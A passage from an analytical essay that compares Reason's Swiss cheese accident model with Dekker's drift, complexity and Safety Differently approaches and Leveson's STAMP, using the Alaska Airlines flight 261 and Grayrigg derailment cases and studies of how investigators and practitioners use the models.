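Other evidence suggests a problem specific to Alaska Airlines. The Seattle Times' *Did Alaska Airlines’ ‘can-do’ ethic go too far?* (2000) reported that a federal grand jury had begun investigating the Oakland base well before the crash, and that 64 mechanics complained afterwards of being "pressured, threatened and intimidated". When the FAA ordered emergency inspections, 6 of Alaska's 34 MD-80s failed because of worn jackscrews, compared with 16 of 1,073 at other airlines. Competition and industry committees affected all these airlines, so they cannot explain why Alaska's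 failure rate was about twelve times as high.

### Defences that interact

Dekker argues that defences affect one another, and that the organisations meant to prevent an accident can help cause it. Alaska Airlines justified its 1996 greasing interval with the manufacturer's new recommendation, and the FAA's inspector accepted it on the same basis. All three organisations relied on the same reasoning, which nobody had tested for the jackscrew, even though each appeared to have checked the interval.

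The longer interval also made other failures more dangerous. If mechanics grease a jackscrew every 350 hours and miss one greasing, it goes 700 hours without fresh grease. If the interval is 2,550 hours, it goes 5,100. Wear checks are also so far apart that nobody may measure the damage in time.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a system has four barriers and that each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a shared pressure, such as a rush to get aircraft back into service, is present 5% of the time and raises each barrier's failure rate to one half. The joint probability becomes:

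(0.95 × 0.1⁴) + (0.05 × 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.0032, or about 1 in 310.

The risk is about 32 times as high, yet an inspector who tested each barrier separately would notice little, because each would fail 12% of the time instead of 10%. Multiplying the four failure rates would give an estimated risk of about 1 in 4,800.

Leveson accuses Reason of assuming that barriers are independent. Reason's theory doesn't require this, since a latent condition such as understaffing can weaken several defences at once. But showing the defences as a row of separate slices makes it look natural to calculate as if they were independent, and users have to know to correct for this.

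Adding a defence can also have unwanted effects. In his 2025 tribute to Reason, Dekker describes how some hospitals had nurses wear bright "do not disturb" vests while handling medicines, to prevent interruptions that might lead to errors. He says the vests led to more interruptions because they made nurses easier to find on a busy ward. He cites no trial or figures, so the example illustrates how a defence might backfire but does not establish that these vests did.

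### Is the Swiss cheese model static?

Larouzée and Le Coze reply that, as far as they know, critics attack only the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore Reason's earlier versions. That isn't true of Dekker, whose 2004 paper criticises "the structuralist models of the 1990's", with their latent failures and resident pathogens. The earlier drawings don't fully address his criticism either. The 1995 version had feedback arrows, but an arrow from managers to the workplace doesn't explain why managers now accept a longer interval than they would have ten years ago.

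Larouzée and Le Coze also call Reason's model systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including senior managers' decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who says that Reason blames front-line workers, but Dekker had already agreed that these models direct attention to the organisation behind an error. He objected that they do not explain how the organisation's standards change. Larouzée and Le Coze use "systemic" to mean that a model takes in the whole system, whereas Dekker uses it to mean that a model represents how the system's parts keep changing one another. They come close to conceding this when they write that Rasmussen's approach, from which the idea of drift comes, deals with emergent patterns more explicitly than Reason's pathogens do.

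Their third argument is that critics have motives for attacking the model, since researchers make their names by challenging established authors and consultants profit by offering something newer. Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy themselves, with clients such as British Airways, and Larouzée and Le Coze describe Swiss cheese as a product that conquered a market and so became a target for rivals. Such motives may help explain why the criticism has been so persistent, and Reason's defenders may have commercial motives too, but neither side's motives affect whether the model is static.

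Reason defended the Swiss cheese model in 2008, in a passage that Larouzée and Le Coze quote. "I still think of it as a systemic model," he wrote, adding that there is no single right view of accidents and that practical usefulness matters more than truth, which is mostly unknowable. He said the model was mainly about how unsafe acts and latent conditions combine to get past the defences. That is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, but it does not answer Dekker's criticism, which concerns how weaknesses develop rather than how they combine. Reason seems to have noticed this gap himself, as Dekker recalls that he once added a little mouse nibbling at one of the slices.

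Consultants have since tried to fill this gap. Hoffman and Wilkinson (2011), in *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention*, studied offshore oil drilling with a diagram of how barriers change over time. In their diagram, working barriers break down, usually unnoticed. Managers discover some of the broken ones and repair some of those, and they may also invest in new ones. They argue that beyond a certain number, extra barriers can make an accident more likely, because they make the system harder to understand and encourage complacency. Hoffman and Wilkinson's work suggests that the model can be made dynamic, but they had to add the mechanism Dekker says is missing.

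Dominic Cooper, an independent researcher on safety culture, instead objects to the view that accidents emerge from complex systems and therefore can't be prevented. In *Rule-6 tames complexity* (2024), he compares this view to learned helplessness. He uses the physicist Michel Baranger's six rules for recognising a complex system, the sixth of which is that the system's different levels both cooperate and compete. Cooper says he cannot think of any management or production system inside an organisation that meets all six, and concludes that organisations are complicated rather than complex and their accidents are foreseeable.

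Cooper's argument is weakened by his example for the sixth rule. He describes executives who demand lower costs and higher output from the people they expect to work safely, the same conflict Dekker puts at the centre of drift. Cooper's remedy of finding such conflicts and putting controls on them would suit Dekker quite well. In 2004 Dekker wanted organisations to learn to recognise the limits of safe operation and steer back from them, so he doesn't hold that drift is unstoppable either. He also suggested control models as one way to represent drift.

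Cooper's argument about foresight is stronger. In November 1999, less than three months before the crash, the supervisor of the FAA office responsible for Alaska Airlines warned in a memorandum that, without more inspectors, the risk of "incidents or accidents at Alaska Airlines is heightened". He could not have known which part would fail, but he did foresee a higher risk of an accident at that airline.

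## Dekker's alternatives, and how Swiss cheese compares in use

The supervisor was close to the work, and his memorandum gave his superiors feedback that their control of a hazard was weakening. Control and feedback are central to the first alternative Dekker proposed, in 2004. He later turned to complexity theory, and then to an approach he calls Safety Differently. An investigator would work differently under each of the three.

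### Control models

Dekker took his first alternative from Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who treats safety as a control problem. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), divides an industry into levels, such as the regulator, the company's managers and its mechanics. Each level limits what the level below may do. These limits, called safety constraints, include physical barriers and rules such as a maximum time between greasings.

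Anyone who controls something needs an accurate picture of it and feedback on whether the control is working. A thermostat next to a radiator switches the heating off while the rest of the room is still cold, because its feedback is poor. Managers can make a similar mistake when they judge maintenance by the absence of accidents. Lower levels also constrain higher ones, since managers cannot act on problems that nobody reports to them. In this model, drift is the gradual erosion of constraints or their enforcement.

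An investigator using a control model starts from the sequence of events, then asks of each constraint that failed who was responsible for it, who loosened it, what they believed about the hazard and what information reached them. Dekker also cites Rasmussen's advice to study people's normal work and the information they receive, which an organisation can do before anything goes wrong.

His one reservation was that the levels are an analyst's simplification and that some groups don't fit on any of them. For example, regulators, manufacturers and airlines all took part in the committees that produced maintenance guidance for the MD-80.

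Hopkins finds nothing wrong with Leveson's approach but calls it very similar to Reason's. An eroded constraint and a hole in a barrier can be the same weakness. But someone using STAMP also has to work out how managers could have known that the barrier was weakening, and nothing in the Swiss cheese drawing prompts that question.

### Systems Thinking 2.0

By 2011 Dekker was relying mainly on complexity theory. Under what he calls Systems Thinking 2.0, an investigator traces the history of decisions, looks for outside pressures such as new competition, and asks why each step seemed normal to the people who took it.

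For flight 261, Dekker went back to 1965, when the US regulator certified the first aircraft of the type. The jackscrew counted as a "structure", not a "system", so it did not need a system safety analysis. Analysts did not treat wear as a type of failure anyway. Later models kept the design without new certification. Dekker concludes that certification should continue throughout an aircraft's life, as people learn how fast its parts wear and how airlines really maintain them.

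Most of his other advice is less definite. He admits that the older approach has a clear agenda, to find the holes and fix the broken parts, and that his own "has much less clarity to offer". Managers can influence a complex system but cannot fully control it, so they should expect surprises. He recommends diversity because people who see a problem differently give an organisation more ways to respond, and because companies tend to promote those who share the prevailing view. But he warns that an organisation with too much diversity may never settle on a course of action. This advice gives a manager a reason to listen to someone like Liotine, the mechanic who wanted to replace the worn part, but no way to tell whether he is right.

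### Investigating through several accounts

In their 2011 paper, Dekker and colleagues drew four rules for investigators from complexity theory:

- Gather as much information as possible, while accepting that nobody can gather all of it.
- Look for different accounts of the accident, and do not assume that when two people disagree one of them must be wrong.
- Consider as many consequences as possible of each finding and recommendation.
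- Make sure that any conclusion can be revised once its flaws become clear.

An investigator might therefore publish the accounts of mechanics, managers and inspectors side by side, with their contradictions, instead of merging them into one. Dekker and colleagues point to several accidents where a rival account enriched the official one. In 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The chief accident inspector attributed the crash mainly to the captain's decision to keep flying low when the crew were unsure of their position. A judge, Peter Mahon, then found that the airline had changed the route in the navigation computer without telling the crew. Gordon Vette, an airline captain, explained how the light could have made the mountain look like flat snow.

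Dekker and colleagues hold that no procedure can show which account of an accident is correct, but they say that some give "more interesting results than others", depending on what the audience wants. An interesting account may be false, so an investigator who asks an airline to spend money needs a better reason than the account's interest.

Their fourth rule points to a better answer. People can find a flaw in a conclusion only if some evidence can count against it. Whether the airline changed the route and whether anyone told the crew are questions of fact. How much responsibility the captain still bore is partly a matter of judgement, so people can go on disagreeing about it. But the recommendation to tell crews about every route change makes sense on either view. An investigator can justify a recommendation by showing that it would help under every account consistent with the evidence.

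Choosing a remedy is harder when the remaining accounts call for opposite ones. Suppose managers say the mechanics ignored a procedure, and the mechanics say nobody could follow it in the time allowed. Stricter enforcement would help if the managers are right and make things worse if the mechanics are. An investigator can settle this by timing the job. If no such test is possible, it is sensible to recommend the measure that is easiest to reverse and state what evidence would change the recommendation. This approach keeps most of what Dekker and colleagues want, including disagreement and revision, but they would have to give up their claim that there is no objective way to tell whose view is right.

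### Safety Differently

In *Safety Differently*, Dekker turns from failures to what makes work go well. He argues that an organisation should judge its safety by capacities such as people's ability to notice trouble, speak up and adapt, rather than by the absence of accidents. He sees workers as a source of solutions, not a problem to control.

If accidents grow out of normal work, counting incidents gives little warning. An investigator would do better to visit a hangar on an ordinary night and ask the mechanics what makes the job difficult and how they manage.

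The Alaska Airlines case shows both the value of this approach and its main difficulty. The mechanic who last greased the jackscrew had started wearing a battery-powered head lamp so that he could see in the dark with both hands free. A visitor looking for people's ability to adapt might have admired this, but it was also a sign that the airline had made the job too hard, and the greasing was still inadequate. Workarounds can keep a system safe or hide growing danger, and an investigator who studies only successful work will struggle to tell which.

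### Leveson against complexity theory

Dekker borrowed from Leveson in 2004, but she rejects complexity theory, which he adopted later. An appendix to her *Safety III* (2020) distinguishes complexity theory from the systems theory behind STAMP. It does not name Dekker, but the argument applies to him. Complexity theory, she writes, describes natural systems in which independent agents arrange themselves into an order that nobody designed. People design aircraft, management structures and regulatory systems. Because they know the design and control changes to it, they can usually predict the behaviour that emerges. She considers complexity theory a poor basis for making such systems safer.

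The greasing interval is a hard case for both of them. People had designed the committees and approvals that governed it, but nobody intended the result. Leveson could say that the design lacked a constraint that would make someone check a longer interval against the engineering reasons for the old one. Her approach requires an organisation to analyse planned changes for new hazards and to watch for unplanned changes. Dekker could reply that the people who do the checking are under the same pressures as everyone else, as the short-staffed FAA office was. Leveson's answer gives an airline something definite to do, though the pressures Dekker describes might gradually lead it to stop.

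Dekker and Leveson also disagree about whether safety conflicts with making money. In 2004 Dekker described staying safe and staying in business as irreconcilable goals. Leveson says that safety and productivity conflict only in the short term, because accidents cost so much. But drift is made up of short-term decisions, and a company that cuts maintenance may save money for years before it has an accident, if it ever has one.

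Leveson spends most of her report attacking Safety-II, Hollnagel's proposal to study why things usually go right, which closely resembles Safety Differently. She calls it "a giant step backward" because it concentrates on the operator and neglects the design of the system. The head lamp example supports her view, since a larger access panel would have helped more than a resourceful mechanic. Her criticism applies less to Dekker than to Hollnagel, because Dekker is interested in certification.

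Leveson even classes Hollnagel's functional resonance method as linear, though it is often cited as a systemic model. Theorists disagree so much about which models are linear that the label is a poor guide to what an investigator can do with them.

### Three methods applied to one derailment

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, compared three methods by applying them to the same accident. The first was a model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had adapted from Swiss cheese and used since 2002. The second was AcciMap, Rasmussen's method, in which an analyst places decisions and events on levels from government down to equipment and draws arrows to show how they influenced one another. The third was STAMP.

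On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The bars that held the points' moving rails the right distance apart had failed one after another. A local track manager had offered to combine a routine inspection with one of his own, partly because staff and access to the track were limited, and then forgot to inspect these points. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission, and the records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. An underlying factor was that Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, did not fully understand how to maintain points of this design.

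Both researchers worked from the official accident report. Underwood applied the ATSB model and STAMP, and Waterson applied AcciMap. They checked each other's results and discussed any disagreements.

| | ATSB model | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | One chart of events, actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences | One chart of decisions, actions and consequences at each level | A diagram of who controlled whom, with several mainly written analyses |
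| Missing feedback to managers | Not on the chart | Not on the chart | Examined for each part of the system |
| Changes over time | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Time needed | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | Longest |

Underwood and Waterson concluded that all three methods support systems thinking and that Swiss cheese is still viable. They thought that the ATSB model suited working investigators, who are under pressure to finish quickly, and that STAMP might suit researchers better.

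Their results show that an investigator who starts from Swiss cheese can look well beyond the front line, but they are weaker evidence for Swiss cheese itself. The ATSB bases its chart on AcciMap, and the researchers added a level for the regulator that the official ATSB model lacks, so they tested a hybrid that already contained some of Rasmussen's ideas. Underwood and Waterson accept that investigators need a method of this kind to apply Swiss cheese properly.

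The study also includes little about drift. Network Rail had reorganised extensively since taking over the tracks in 2002, and a STAMP analysis includes asking how such changes affected safety over time. The researchers could not tell whether the changes had increased the risk, because the official report lacked the information. Reanalysing an accident with a better method cannot supply evidence that nobody collected, so the choice of method probably matters most at the start of an investigation.

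### Reason's defence and what users understand

Critics also complain that Swiss cheese is vague about what the holes are and why they line up. Reason replied in a 2006 paper for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. One of his two co-authors was Hollnagel, whose own classification puts Swiss cheese among the complex linear models. According to Underwood and Waterson, Reason and his co-authors described an accident as an unlikely combination of factors from different levels of a system, and said the row of slices was not meant to show the order of events. This description also answers Leveson's doubt that the drawing can represent a combination of failures, since an accident requires a hole in every slice at once.

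Reason and his co-authors added that he had never intended the model for detailed analysis, so criticising it for lacking detail was unfair. He also held that standard scientific methods could not refute it, because it was never meant to be scientific at that level. That means no accident can confirm it either. Its value then depends on whether it helps people think and communicate, which researchers can test.

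For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), Perneger, a health care researcher in Geneva, gave a questionnaire to people at a conference on health care quality and posted it online. It showed the 2000 drawing of the model without the words "hazards" and "losses", and asked what each part meant. He analysed the answers of the 85 people who said they knew the model quite well or very well. On average they gave 15.3 "correct" answers out of 23, compared with the 11.5 he would expect from guessing.

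Even this modest score overstates how well respondents understood the model. Perneger counted an unticked wrong statement as a correct answer, and 12 of the 23 statements were wrong, so someone who ticked nothing would have scored 12. On average, respondents ticked only 5.3 of the 11 statements that fitted the model, and 2 of the 12 that did not. People who said they knew the model very well did no better than those who said they knew it quite well.

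| Statement that fits the model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients | 72% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | 31% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |

The respondents were volunteers, nobody had validated the questionnaire, and Perneger himself decided which answers were correct. Some respondents may have ticked only the best answer to each question. Still, the survey weakens the case for Swiss cheese as a common language, because the nine in ten respondents who called the model useful disagreed about what it meant.

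Leveson says that the model draws attention to workers' errors. Perneger's respondents disagreed about where such errors appear in the drawing. About three in ten chose a hole, and similar numbers chose the arrow, its tip or the alignment of the holes. Perneger, unlike Leveson, thought the model was "almost too successful" at directing attention to the system. Almost all respondents took the drawing to mean that safety comes from plugging holes, which gives some support to Dekker's claim that people use it this way. Perneger did not test any other model, so the survey cannot show whether people would understand a STAMP diagram better.

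### What investigators use

In 2013 Underwood and Waterson called Swiss cheese the most popular accident model and reported that practitioners had not yet widely adopted the systemic methods. In 2020 Leveson wrote that every industry was using her approach to some degree, but in the same report she described the linear chain of events as the almost universal model in engineering.

NHS England now has investigators study interacting factors and everyday work, while NHS Wales' *Reason's Swiss Cheese Safety Model Toolkit* teaches staff to find the holes in each layer of defence and make them as small and infrequent as possible. The toolkit includes system design, culture and training among these layers, so staff who follow it would examine much of what their English colleagues do.
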